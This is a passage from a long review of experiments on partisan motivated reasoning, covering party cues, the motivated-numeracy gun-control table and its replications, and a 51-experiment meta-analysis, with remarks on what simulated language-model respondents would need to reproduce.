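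Scientific information could raise support relative to the control group, and politicized information could lower it. Warnings, corrections and accuracy prompts all raised average support among people who had encountered politicized information. In the energy experiment, by contrast, an accuracy prompt left opinions close to the control group's. A simulated sample that always became more favourable after an accuracy prompt would therefore fail to reproduce the energy result.

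The fall in support is weaker evidence of a directional goal than the results of the party experiments. Someone who reads that the science is in dispute has a reason to be less sure of it, whatever conclusion they would prefer. To show that politicization works through motive, researchers would need to find that its effect depends on what people want to believe, or that it makes them judge the same evidence by a different standard. The effect of the accuracy prompt is some evidence of motive, but people who try harder to be accurate may just read the correction more carefully.

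### Is it sensible to follow a party?

Many political scientists think that relying on a trusted party is a reasonable way to form an opinion. Most people do not have time to study a welfare bill, but a Democrat who usually agrees with Democratic politicians can learn something about the bill from their support for it. In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994), Arthur Lupia studied how Californians voted on five complicated ballot measures about insurance. Voters who knew little about the measures but knew the insurance industry's position voted much like voters who were well informed.

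On this view, even the effect of polarization could be sensible, because a united party can give a voter more information about a bill than a divided one, and so good reason to follow it more closely. Suppose a Democrat thinks a bill is equally likely to be good or bad by her own standards, and believes her party unites behind 80 per cent of good bills and 10 per cent of bad ones. If the party unites behind this bill, the odds that it is good rise from 1:1 to 8:1, a probability of 89 per cent. Now suppose the party is split, and she believes it splits this way over 15 per cent of good bills and 12 per cent of bad ones. The odds then rise only to 5:4, a probability of 56 per cent.

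The shortcut also explains why Cohen's students responded so strongly when a party endorsed something out of character. It explains less well why they followed their party even though they knew exactly what the welfare policies offered. A liberal who reads that a poor family will receive $250 a month, with no food stamps, does not need a politician to say whether this is generous. She might still think that Democrats know something she doesn't, such as whether the programme will lead to better jobs, but that information would have to be important enough to reverse her usual preference.

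Accuracy prompts only partly test whether people follow their party because of motivated reasoning or as a shortcut. The energy experiment seems to count against the shortcut if following the party is a person's best way of reaching a correct answer, since a greater desire to be correct would give her no reason to stop. But shortcuts are useful mainly because they save effort, and a person who expects to justify her opinion may decide that reading is now worth the effort, so both explanations predict that she will rely less on her party. The shortcut is a weaker explanation for why people rate an argument as weaker when the other party makes it, since they can judge the argument itself. Even then, they could reasonably be relying on what they already believe about the issue or the party's honesty.

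### Arguments that contradict a party leader

People might stop listening to arguments for a position when their party's leader opposes it. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested this in *Partisans' Receptivity to Persuasive Messaging Is Undiminished by Countervailing Party Leader Cues* (2023), with 4,531 American participants, 24 policy issues and 48 messages containing arguments and evidence. Some participants read a message, some learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, opposed the message's position, and some received both.

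The leaders' positions influenced people's attitudes, often more than the messages did. But the messages were about as persuasive when the leader disagreed as when participants did not know the leader's position. Suppose a message raises support for a policy by four points and a leader's opposition lowers it by eight. A person who receives both ends up four points less favourable than at the start, instead of eight, so the message has its full effect even though support falls overall.

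This result extends Coppock's argument about persuasion to a case that Coppock mostly left out, and it partly conflicts with the finding that polarized parties make arguments matter less. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus had people weigh two opposing arguments, each backed by a party, while Tappin and colleagues measured the effect of adding one message to a leader's position. People may discount an argument when it comes from the other party but not when they know that their own leader disagrees with it. The experiment by Tappin and colleagues is stronger evidence on whether party loyalty generally blocks persuasion, because it had many participants and covered 24 issues instead of two.

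Simulated Democrats and Republicans would have to favour policies their own party endorses. They would have to do so more when the prompt describes the parties as polarized, even if the other side has the stronger argument. An accuracy prompt would have to return their opinions of the energy law to the control group's level, and raise support for fracking and carbon nanotubes among respondents who had read politicized information.

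## The gun control data table and numerical ability

*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) tested for political bias with a question that has a correct answer. An opinion about a bill, by contrast, can't be marked wrong, even if a party's endorsement biased it. Participants read a small table of invented data about gun control and answered a question about what it showed. They were more likely to read the table correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, and this gap was widest among those who were best with numbers. "Motivated numeracy" usually refers to this widening. Later experiments have mostly found the gap again, but have seldom found that it widens with numerical ability.

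### Working the table

The participants read that a city government was deciding whether to ban people from carrying concealed handguns in public. Researchers had counted how many cities with and without such a ban saw crime rise or fall over the following year.

| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether crime was more likely to fall or to rise in cities with a ban than in cities without one. The most noticeable number in the table is 223, the count of cities with a ban where crime rose, and it makes bans look harmful. The top row shows that crime rose in these cities about three times as often as it fell, but it leaves out the cities without a ban. Comparing the 223 with the 107 below it in the left-hand column, the cities without a ban where crime rose, is also misleading because the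 table contains more than twice as many cities with a ban as without one.

The correct method is to compare proportions. Crime rose in 223 of the 298 cities with a ban (74.8 per cent) and in 107 of the 128 cities without one (83.6 per cent). Crime was less likely to rise where there was a ban, so the data support gun control. A rough calculation is enough to see this, since rises outnumbered falls by about three to one in cities with a ban and about five to one in the rest.

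Other participants saw the same four numbers with the column headings swapped, so that 223 became the number of cities where crime fell. The swap reverses both the correct answer and the wrong answer that a glance at the table suggests. The arithmetic stays the same, so this is a matched-information design. In the version above, the correct answer would be congenial to a typical Democrat and uncongenial to a typical Republican, and in the swapped version the reverse would be true.

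The remaining participants saw the same numbers presented as results from a skin cream trial, with patients in place of cities and rashes that got better or worse. The parties do not disagree about skin cream, so this control shows how well people read the table without politics. People may still have expectations about skin cream, though. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) reports two British experiments with similar tables. In one, people with strongly authoritarian views read the skin cream table correctly 68 per cent of the time when the cream worked, but only 36 per cent of the time when it made rashes worse. Perhaps they found a harmful skin cream implausible. The other experiment did not show this pattern.

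### Identity-protective cognition

Kahan and colleagues designed the experiment to test two explanations of why the public argues about facts that science can investigate. One is that people understand too little science and rely on quick impressions. If so, people who are good with numbers should read the table correctly whichever side it favours, and the partisan gap should shrink as ability rises.

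The other explanation is identity-protective cognition, the theory that people assess evidence in ways that protect their standing in a group they belong to. On this theory, one citizen's view of handgun bans has practically no effect on the law or on that citizen's safety, even if that view is wrong. But someone who disagrees with their group can lose friends, the trust of colleagues and even work. Each person therefore has good reason to believe what the group believes, although everyone suffers if the whole society reasons this way and cannot agree on which policies work.

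Kahan and colleagues think very few facts acquire this kind of social meaning. Americans do not divide along political lines over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for instance. On questions like that, people with a better grasp of science should give more accurate answers.

When a fact does divide the groups, the theory predicts that ability widens the division. Suppose a Democrat who is good with numbers sees the version of the table printed above. A glance at the 223 suggests that bans increase crime. She does not like this conclusion, so she works out the proportions and finds that the table supports the ban. If she sees the swapped version, a glance suggests that bans reduce crime. She is satisfied, stops there and gets the answer wrong. A Democrat who cannot compare proportions cannot calculate the correct answer in either case. Numerical skill should therefore help people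 mainly when the correct answer suits their politics. Taber and Lodge had found a similar pattern with political knowledge.

The Democrat in the story would act the same way if she never thought about her group and simply double-checked any result that contradicted her beliefs. The philosophy paper *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) disputes that identity protection explains the effect.

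### The original result

In 2013, 1,111 American adults took part online. Each saw only one of the four tables. They also answered nine word problems that measured numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. On average, they got 3.7 right. Kahan and colleagues combined party and ideology into a single scale running from liberal Democrat to conservative Republican.

Overall, 59 per cent of participants chose the wrong answer, more than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In the skin cream version, only 48 per cent of people in the top half for numeracy were right. Among participants who had solved at least seven of the nine numeracy problems, 75 per cent were right about the skin cream, but only 57 per cent were right about gun control.

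To see where people applied their numerical skill, Kahan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the answers. They used it to compare two people with the same politics, one who had solved seven of the numeracy problems and one who had solved three.

| Extra chance of a correct answer with high numeracy, in percentage points | Congenial answer | Uncongenial answer |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 | 11 |
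| Conservative Republicans | 21 | 3 |

Numeracy helped people on both sides considerably when the correct answer suited their politics and much less when it did not, so the partisan gap grew with numeracy. Among people with low numeracy, those who would welcome the correct answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those who would not. Among people with high numeracy, the difference was 45 points. The skin cream tables produced no meaningful partisan difference at either level.

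Kahan and colleagues considered whether people were just stating their party's view without looking at the numbers. If everyone had done this, people with low numeracy would have been right as often as the others whenever the correct answer fit their party's view. They were right less often, so at least some of the numerate participants must have worked through the table.

The evidence that the gap widens is weaker than these figures suggest. The 20-point difference between 45 and 25 has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could be as small as 4 points or as large as 36. Only about a tenth of the participants solved seven or more of the numeracy problems, and about half of those saw a gun control table, which leaves roughly 55 people split between two versions of the table and two political sides. The estimates for high numeracy therefore depend heavily on the model's assumptions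 about how accuracy changes with numeracy.

Unexpectedly, a participant with average politics and average numeracy was 26 percentage points more likely to be right when the table showed that bans increased crime than when it showed that they decreased it. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people on both sides expected a ban to fail. Sampling only one side would therefore have given a misleading estimate of partisan bias.

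### The dispute over sampling

An early attempt to repeat the result failed. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found bias in how people read political data, but it was no greater among the numerate. They also found that when participants had to consider competing interpretations before answering, the numerate were more likely to accept a correct but unwelcome reading. This would make sense if the numerate Democrat's mistake is to stop looking too soon, because considering competing interpretations lets her see the correct reading without having to search for it.

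But Mark Brandt pointed out, in a guest post on Kahan's website, that this study had only 66 participants, all students, and that 1 per cent of them were conservative. That is one person, so no analysis of the data can estimate how numeracy affects conservatives. Brandt also objected that each student had solved several problems, whereas Kahan's participants had solved one.

Kahan and Peters made this argument more generally in a 2017 paper whose title called rumours of nonreplication "greatly exaggerated". They argued that a fair test needs a large sample of ordinary Americans, and that small convenience samples might miss the effect. They also reported replicating the original result with 1,596 people.

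Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tried to meet this objection by using AmeriSpeak, a probability panel, whose organisers invite randomly selected people instead of taking volunteers. They first confirmed with one of the original authors that the panel was representative enough to answer the criticism. Their sample of 2,355 was twice the size of the original.

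Each participant received one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. They stated their position on it, took a nine-question numeracy test, and then read a table with the same numbers Kahan and colleagues used. Participants were 9.3 percentage points (margin of error about 4 points) more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer supported their position. The gap fell only to 8.1 points when Stagnaro and colleagues allowed for participants' prior beliefs about the topic.

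More numerate participants were more often right, equally so for congenial and uncongenial results. Stagnaro and colleagues estimated the interaction, meaning the extra benefit of numeracy when the result is congenial, at 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points for each unit on their numeracy scale. The p-value was 0.94, so if numeracy made no difference to the gap in accuracy between congenial and uncongenial results, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero 94 per cent of the time.

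Some of the paper's confidence intervals contain errors. The interval for the interaction runs from −0.04 to 0.0043, and the upper limit is probably a misprint for something like 0.043. The interval for the overall benefit of numeracy, 0.035 to 0.077, does not include the estimate of 0.111. The exact size of that benefit is therefore uncertain, but the conclusion about the gap does not depend on it.

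On gun control, the original topic, the gap was 19 points in the less numerate half of participants and 2 points in the more numerate half. This is, if anything, the opposite of the pattern Kahan and colleagues had reported, but with fewer than 500 people per topic, the reversal was not statistically significant. The gap seemed to grow with numeracy only on taxation, and that result was not significant either.

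The study is much better evidence than the original on whether the gap widens with ability in the American public, because it is larger, covers five topics and uses a sample chosen to satisfy the critics. A defender of the original finding might still object that taking a numeracy test just before the table prompted people to calculate, which could have helped the numerate to check an answer they liked.

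It also found a smaller gap of 9.3 points, which corresponds to an r of about 0.09 if about half the answers were correct. The average r in the meta-analysis by Ditto and colleagues was 0.245.

### Other countries and other topics

Stagnaro and colleagues counted one earlier success by an independent team, which used climate change data in Australia, along with six failures and three mixed results. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, had listed four successes, including the one by Kahan and Peters. These counts depend partly on how researchers define motivated numeracy. Connor and colleagues say they reproduced the effect, by which they mean the gap between congenial and uncongenial results, but they found no sign that numeracy widened that gap.

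The 746 participants in Connor and colleagues' study were mostly British, and the political table was about whether a stricter entry policy for immigrants reduced radicalization. People were right only 43 per cent of the time across the political and skin cream tables. Those with above-average numeracy scored 46 per cent and the rest 40 per cent. The researchers had planned for 1,600 participants but could not afford them, so they could have missed a modest interaction. They also asked everyone to research the topic online for ten minutes before seeing the table, which might have changed how people approached it.

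Sample size is less of a problem in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021), which had 3,000 participants. It found no general interaction between ideology and numeracy, according to *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (Yu and Opfer, 2024). Gustafsson and colleagues found none in their British experiments either, but they did find that political content reduced accuracy more among numerate people. In their second experiment, highly numerate participants were right 85 per cent of the time about skin cream and 75 per cent of the time about a political topic, while the least numerate did about equally badly on both. Kahan and colleagues had seen a similar drop, from 75 to 57 per cent. So politics may well interfere with numerical skill, even if it does not make skilled people more partisan than others.

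The partisan gap did not appear in one study of COVID-19 topics. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, tested Americans in October 2020 with tables about lockdowns, face masks, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine. The 1,114 Democrats and Republicans in the analysis read the tables about equally well whichever result the tables showed, and numeracy made no difference to this.

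However, participants' existing beliefs still influenced their answers. One table, which Maguire and colleagues had intended as a neutral control, compared how often patients with COVID-19 and patients with flu had a dry cough. When the table showed that a dry cough was more common with COVID-19, 84 per cent of participants answered correctly. When the headings were swapped, 91 per cent answered incorrectly. In both versions, most participants answered that a dry cough was more common with COVID-19, which Democrats and Republicans alike already believed.

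The vaccine may have produced no gap because the parties' positions on it were not yet clear. Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate for vice-president, had expressed doubts about a vaccine released by the Trump administration, so Maguire and colleagues expected Democrats to be more suspicious of it than Republicans. The lack of a gap on masks and lockdowns is more surprising, because the parties disagreed openly about both. Even when parties disagree on a topic, their supporters do not necessarily differ in how they read data about it.

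### Easier tables

If people rely on their politics because the table is hard, an easier table should reduce the bias. Gustafsson and colleagues describe how Baker and colleagues (2020) tested this with simpler numbers. In one easy version, the split was 20 to 10 in one group and 15 to 15 in the other, so even someone who read only the top row would get the right answer. People solved the easy tables more often, but their bias shrank only slightly, so misleading numbers cannot be the whole reason for it.

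Gustafsson and colleagues tried giving participants more help. Their political table showed whether support for Islamic extremism rose or fell in German towns that relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms. They compared people who scored unusually high on a questionnaire about authoritarian and traditional attitudes with people who scored unusually low. Everyone answered first with the plain table and then with help.

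In the first experiment, the help was a short text that worked through the whole calculation and gave the resulting percentages. Correct answers rose from 53 to 63 per cent across the political and skin cream tables, but the bias declined only slightly. Participants earned £1.50 whatever they answered, and many probably did not read the text closely. In the second experiment, Gustafsson and colleagues put the percentages in the table itself.

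| Correct answers on the prayer room table | Congenial result | Uncongenial result |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers, counts only | 64% | 31% |
| High scorers, percentages added | 64% | 62% |
| Low scorers, counts only | 66% | 47% |
| Low scorers, percentages added | 87% | 74% |

The gap almost disappeared among high scorers and fell from 19 to 13 points among low scorers. No group saw the plain table twice, so some of the improvement could have come from having a second look. But participants in the first experiment also had a second look and remained largely biased, so the percentages probably caused most of the improvement. This fits Kunda's view that directional reasoning needs some support, since a table that prints 75 per cent beside 84 per cent is hard to interpret in any other way.

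Yu and Opfer replaced the table with two horizontal lines of equal length, one for each group, shaded to show the share of good and bad outcomes. Among 1,000 American adults, 56 per cent answered correctly with the lines and 43 per cent with the table. The lines helped about as much with skin cream as with gun control, so they seem to have made the problem easier without specifically reducing political bias.

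In the same study, numeracy widened the gap between people whose existing opinion matched the data and people whose opinion did not, but not the gap between political groups. The gap by existing opinion widened for skin cream as well as gun control, which suggests that prior belief can produce the pattern without any threat to a person's political identity. This analysis was not part of the original plan, though, and it needs repeating.

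To match the human results, simulated respondents who see only the counts would have to misread the table about half the time and answer correctly roughly nine percentage points more often when the result suits their politics. The more numerate ones would also have to do better whichever side the result favours. A language model that always solves the table cannot show the political gap in accuracy, because it makes no errors that politics could influence.

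## How large the effect is across 51 experiments

Switching a party endorsement moved Cohen's students by more than two points on a seven-point scale. In the data table experiment by Stagnaro and colleagues, a congenial answer raised accuracy by only nine percentage points. A meta-analysis by Ditto and colleagues combines 51 experiments with 18,815 American participants and estimates an average partisan bias effect of r = 0.245, or a d of about 0.5. But the effect varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to the result of any single experiment.

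### Which experiments counted

Ditto and colleagues searched databases for terms such as "motivated reasoning", asked researchers for unpublished work, and found more than 1,500 articles, chapters and dissertations. To qualify, a study had to use a matched-information design, ask participants to judge the material itself, record whether they were on the left or the right, and include only people in the United States.

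These rules admitted the 1979 death penalty experiment, Cohen's welfare study, the energy law experiment by Bolsen, Druckman and Cook, and the original gun control table. They excluded Taber and Lodge's experiments, in which the arguments for and against each policy differed in content, so participants might have preferred one set because it was better.

Only 11 of the 48 qualifying articles gave enough information to calculate separate effects for liberals and conservatives. Ditto and colleagues requested data for the other 37 and dropped ten whose authors did not reply or no longer had the data. The remaining 38 articles contained the 51 experiments.

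### The average and the spread

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average effect runs from 0.208 to 0.280, so the average is almost certainly above zero. The effect was statistically significant in 39 of the 51 experiments. Individual results range from almost nothing, in a 2013 study by Groenendyk on outsourcing, to Cohen's very large effect.

| Experiment | Topic | Participants | r |
|---|---|---|---|
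| Cohen | Welfare | 79 | 0.696 |
| Lord and colleagues | Capital punishment | 48 | 0.643 |
| Mullinix | Tax cuts and education | 759 | 0.495 |
| Bolsen, Druckman and Cook | Energy law | 153 | 0.361 |
| Kahan and colleagues | Gun control | 397 | 0.212 |
| Groenendyk | Outsourcing | 161 | 0.001 |

The two best-known experiments, by Cohen and by Lord and colleagues, have the two largest effects of the 51. Both studied small groups of committed students, and a researcher who used either result as the human standard would expect far too much bias from an ordinary sample.

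Some of this spread is chance, because small samples produce erratic results. To estimate how much, Ditto and colleagues calculated a statistic called Q, which would be close to 50 if all 51 experiments had the same true effect. Q was 308, which implies that about five-sixths of the variation reflects real differences between the experiments.

The true effects have an estimated standard deviation of 0.12. The 95 per cent prediction interval, which extends about two standard deviations either side of the average, is 0.003 to 0.486, or roughly 0 to 1.1 in terms of d. If true effects follow a bell curve, 95 per cent of them should fall in this range, including those of future experiments.

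The prediction interval is a fairer comparison than the confidence interval for a single experiment on a language model, because one simulated experiment is like one more human experiment. The confidence interval covers uncertainty about the average, and it narrows as researchers add experiments. The prediction interval stays wide because topics and materials differ between experiments. Only 14 of the 51 human experiments had results inside the confidence interval, and nine had an r below 0.10. If a new matched-information experiment on a language model gave an r of 0.10, the result would be far below the confidence interval, but that by itself wouldn't show that the model had too little bias.

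The comparison is also very lenient, since a model with hardly any bias would fall within its range. When a simulation repeats a particular human experiment, that experiment's result is a better standard.

### What d = 0.5 looks like

In the earlier example of a seven-point scale, a d of 0.5 is the difference of three-quarters of a point. A randomly chosen rating of congenial material would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of uncongenial material about 64 per cent of the time. Nobody could reliably detect a bias of this size from one person's answer.

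An experiment needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5 per cent level. For a d of 0.5, that is 64 people who see the congenial version and 64 who see the uncongenial one. An effect half as large requires four times as many people. Even with 64 in each group, repeated experiments would typically give a d between 0.15 and 0.85 when the true value is 0.5.

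A simulated sample has the opposite problem. A researcher can easily collect 10,000 replies to each version, enough that a d of 0.04, or 0.06 points on the same scale, would usually be significant. A significant result is therefore almost no evidence that a model resembles people, so the comparison has to be between effect sizes.

### Features that might change the effect

Ditto and colleagues looked for moderators, features of a study that make the effect larger or smaller. They compared studies that varied the source of the material, such as the party behind a policy, with studies that varied its content, such as a research finding. They also compared studies by type of sample, type of information, topic, and measure of political orientation.

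| Feature | Experiments | Average r |
|---|---|---|
| Source varied | 27 | 0.251 |
| Content varied | 24 | 0.236 |
| Representative samples | 16 | 0.281 |
| Students | 12 | 0.251 |
| Online samples | 19 | 0.208 |
| Scientific information | 16 | 0.268 |
| Other information | 35 | 0.235 |

No moderator was statistically significant. The similar figures for source and content are still some evidence against the idea that people were mostly using a trusted party as a shortcut, because varying the source should then have produced clearly more bias than varying the content.

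The results by topic are harder to interpret. The average effect ranged from 0.192 for abortion to 0.334 for environmental policy, but each topic had only three to six experiments. A survey by MacCoun and Paletz (2009), which counts as four of the 51 experiments, gave different participants research on different topics. The effect was 0.012 for gun control, 0.237 for education, 0.290 for capital punishment and 0.562 for medical marijuana. With about 150 people per topic, chance alone is very unlikely to produce a gap as wide as the one between gun control and marijuana. But the other two gun control experiments found effects of 0.212 and 0.366, so the exact materials probably matter as well as the topic.

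The analysis also left out several factors that individual experiments suggest matter, including political knowledge, party polarization and accuracy prompts. It classed every participant as left or right, without distinguishing mild from committed partisans. Ditto and colleagues think the strength of partisans' commitment probably matters a good deal.

### Unpublished experiments

Journals may be more willing to publish experiments that find bias, which would make the published average too high. The 42 published experiments averaged 0.266 (a d of about 0.55), and the nine unpublished ones averaged 0.139 (a d of about 0.28). A difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.012).

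Ditto and colleagues also checked whether smaller experiments had larger effects, which could mean that small experiments with weak results were missing. They found no reliable sign of this (p = 0.42). But the test can easily miss such an absence when true effects vary this much, so the gap between published and unpublished work is still a reason to suspect that 0.245 is somewhat high. An experimenter who planned for a d of 0.28 would need about 200 people per group instead of 64.

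### Are liberals and conservatives equally biased?

Ditto and colleagues found an average effect of 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives. When they compared the two groups within each experiment, the average difference was 0.009, with a confidence interval from −0.020 to 0.038. This comparison tests a prediction by some psychologists, who associate conservatism with a need for order and certainty and so expect conservatives to resist unwelcome information more than liberals do.

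Single experiments are poorly suited to testing whether the effect differs in size between conservatives and liberals. If the effect were d = 0.625 among conservatives and d = 0.375 among liberals, an experiment with equal numbers of each would need about 2,000 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The largest of the 51 experiments had 1,633.

The materials can also make one side look more biased. On the gun control table, the effect was 0.072 for liberals and 0.352 for conservatives, but some of that gap is because participants overall read the version unfavourable to bans better. In the gun control part of MacCoun and Paletz's survey, conservatives rated the liberal-friendly version higher, giving an effect of −0.248. Averaging over many experiments removes this distortion only if the materials favour each side about equally.

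In *False Equivalence*, the psychologists Baron and Jost (2019) disputed the finding that left and right are equally biased. One of their main objections was that researchers had picked topics and procedures for other purposes, in ways that avoided differences between the two sides. Ditto et al. (2019) replied in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* that a mostly liberal profession might just as easily have picked topics that hid liberal bias, and they doubted that anyone could define a representative sample of political topics. Neither group has shown which way the choices lean, so the finding of equal bias holds for the topics researchers studied but may not hold for politics as a whole.

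Baron and Jost also denied that the experiments measure irrational bias, because it can be reasonable for people to judge new information by their existing beliefs. Ditto et al. replied that someone who judged evidence only by its fit with existing beliefs could never learn from evidence against them. They gave three examples that they thought prior belief could hardly explain. People judge the same protest as more intimidating when they oppose its cause, the same dirty campaign trick as worse when the other party uses it, and the same unclear ballot mark as less valid when it favours the other candidate.

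The ballot example is the clearest in principle, because a voter's choice of candidate doesn't affect whether a mark is legible. But in the meta-analysis its effect was only 0.041, in a sample of 100 people, and was not significant. The protest and campaign tricks examples had significant effects of 0.366 and 0.194.

Ditto et al. also described four such results to 401 Americans, and more than 90 per cent called each one biased. This is good evidence of how people use the word "biased", but weak evidence that the judgements are irrational, because the public could be wrong about that.

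Another disagreement was about accuracy. Baron and Jost argued that it makes no sense to discuss bias without a standard of accuracy, and that liberals reason better on the whole. Ditto et al. replied that accuracy describes people's beliefs, while bias describes how they reach them. Two people could apply the same double standard and still differ in accuracy because one of them gets more accurate news.

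Later research has measured accuracy and partisan double standards separately. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, combined data from 31 American experiments in which 11,561 people judged whether headlines were true. Republicans were worse than Democrats at telling true headlines from false ones. Participants were also more likely to call a headline true when it suited their politics, but whether it suited their politics did not reliably change how well they told true from false. Republicans could therefore be less accurate without having a stronger double standard.

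Two other studies found more bias among liberals. *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, which used a realistic selection of news, found that congeniality influenced liberals' beliefs more than conservatives'. *Empathic Conservatives and Moralizing Liberals* found that people felt more empathy for their own political side, and that this effect was larger for liberals (r = 0.52) than for conservatives (r = 0.36) across four studies. Both results count against the idea that conservatives are generally more biased, but neither overturns the meta-analysis, because the first study used real news items, which are not matched, and the second measured empathy rather than ratings of evidence.

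Ditto et al. accept that their analysis does not settle the question, and suspect that the answer depends on the topic, the period and the kind of bias. A design in *Of preferences and priors* could help, in which some participants rate a study's methods before they learn its result. This gives an impartial rating to compare with everyone else's.

### Evidence since 2016

Ditto and colleagues last searched for studies in December 2016, so their estimate covers almost nothing from the years since Donald Trump took office. They acknowledge that the size of the bias may change over time. They also included only American participants, so the estimate may not hold in other countries.

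Newer meta-analyses have mostly dealt with news headlines. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, analysed 67 articles with participants from 40 countries. In the 31 samples that varied congeniality, people were more sceptical of uncongenial news (d = 0.78). This measure adds the fall in ratings for true headlines to the fall for false ones, so the average fall per headline is half as much, about 0.39, compared with 0.5 in the 51 experiments. The headlines for each side also differed in content, so the comparison with matched material is only approximate.

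Truth influenced these ratings much more than politics did. On average, people rated true headlines 1.12 standard deviations higher than false ones. But PsyPost's *Troubling study shows politics can trump truth to a surprising degree* describes a study from a presidential election in which congeniality affected ratings 1.4 to 2.2 times as much as truth did. The size of the bias therefore seems to vary as much for headlines as it does for policies and research.

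To match the human results, simulated respondents would have to rate politically congenial material about half a standard deviation higher than uncongenial material across many topics, with biases of similar size on the left and the right. The effect would also have to vary from one experiment to another about as much as it does in experiments on people, from almost nothing to about twice the average.

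## Experiments that separate motive from prior belief

Baron and Jost argue that existing beliefs can reasonably affect how people judge new information. If they are right, participants could produce most of the results described so far, including a partisan bias effect of d = 0.5, without wanting any particular conclusion to be true. Several experiments have tried to rule out this explanation, with mixed results. People trust messages they welcome somewhat more than their prior beliefs can justify, but learning which party backs an unfamiliar policy does not seem to distort how they use other information about it.

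### Biased ratings without a motive

Bayes' rule describes how a person who cares only about the truth should change a belief. In terms of odds,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Under Bayes' rule, the odds a person gives a claim after seeing some evidence (the posterior odds) equal the odds they gave it before (the prior odds) multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, points out that the rule specifies what to do with a likelihood ratio but not how to arrive at one.

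Suppose a reader is 80 per cent sure that executions deter murder, and has no preference about whether they do. She thinks the study she is about to read has an even chance of being sound. Sound studies get the right answer 90 per cent of the time, and unsound ones are right half the time.

A sound study will find deterrence with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and an unsound one with probability 0.5. A finding of deterrence therefore multiplies the odds that the study is sound by 0.74/0.5, or 1.48, which raises the chance from 50 to 60 per cent. The opposite finding has a probability of 0.26 if the study is sound and 0.5 if it is not, so it lowers the chance that the study is sound to 34 per cent.

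The same calculation for a reader who is only 20 per cent sure of deterrence gives the mirror image.

| | Reader 80% sure of deterrence | Reader 20% sure of deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the study is sound, if it finds deterrence | 60% | 34% |
| Chance the study is sound, if it finds the opposite | 34% | 60% |
| Belief in deterrence after a study finding it | 90% | 37% |
| Belief in deterrence after a study finding the opposite | 63% | 10% |

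Each reader rates the study 26 points higher when its result supports her view, and she would be making a mistake if she rated both results alike. Both readers still move their beliefs towards whatever the study found. Guess and Coppock observed this combination in real participants. Similarly, in Kunda's caffeine study, the women who found the article less convincing still moved their estimates of their own risk substantially towards it.

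Beliefs can also polarize without any bias. In an example of Kahan's, three Democrats and three Republicans read a study on whether humans cause global warming, and all six consider its result three times as likely if humans do as if they don't. The study is new to the Democrats, so each of them triples their odds that humans cause warming. Two of the Republicans had already read it and taken it into account, so their beliefs don't change. The third starts with odds of 0.01 to 1, and tripling them raises her confidence from 1 to 3 per cent. The Democrats' average confidence rises from 64 to 81 per cent, while the Republicans' stays at about 26.

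A motive can produce the same low rating of an unwelcome study. In *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, the political scientist Andrew Little supposes that people choose the conclusion with the highest sum of two quantities: the logarithm of its probability given the evidence, and the value they place on believing it. A reader might have no opinion on whether executions deter, but want them to, and read a study that finds they do not. The most probable conclusion is that the study is sound and executions do not deter. It is 1.8 times as probable as the most probable conclusion in which executions do deter, which is that they deter and the study is unsound. If the value she places on believing in deterrence exceeds the logarithm of 1.8, she will reject the study, even though she has no feelings about the study itself.

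### Why the usual designs cannot tell the two apart

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise the two most common designs, outcome switching and party cues. In outcome switching, researchers describe the same methods as reaching either a congenial or an uncongenial result. Both designs rely on the excludability assumption, which is that switching the result or the party affects participants' answers only through their political motivation.

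The switch usually changes other things too. In *Bayesian or biased?* (2020), the same three researchers explain that a result that challenges people's politics also tends to contradict their beliefs about the specific issue, and that such contradictions affect reasoning even on topics with no political content. Random assignment does not solve this problem, because even when similar people see each version, the versions still differ in both how well they suit people's politics and how well they fit their prior beliefs.

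This is a strong argument against treating a biased rating as proof of motive, but it does not show that prior belief causes the bias. When Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for prior beliefs in their data table experiment, most of the partisan gap remained, though survey questions may measure those beliefs imperfectly.

*The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2018) describes an experiment by Bolsen and Druckman in which a message about the scientific consensus increased belief in human-caused climate change among most groups, but not among Republicans who knew a lot about politics or science. These Republicans may have rejected the message because they did not want it to be true, but they could just as well have wanted the truth and had little trust in climate scientists. Druckman and McGrath call this the observational equivalence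 problem, because both explanations predict the same answers.

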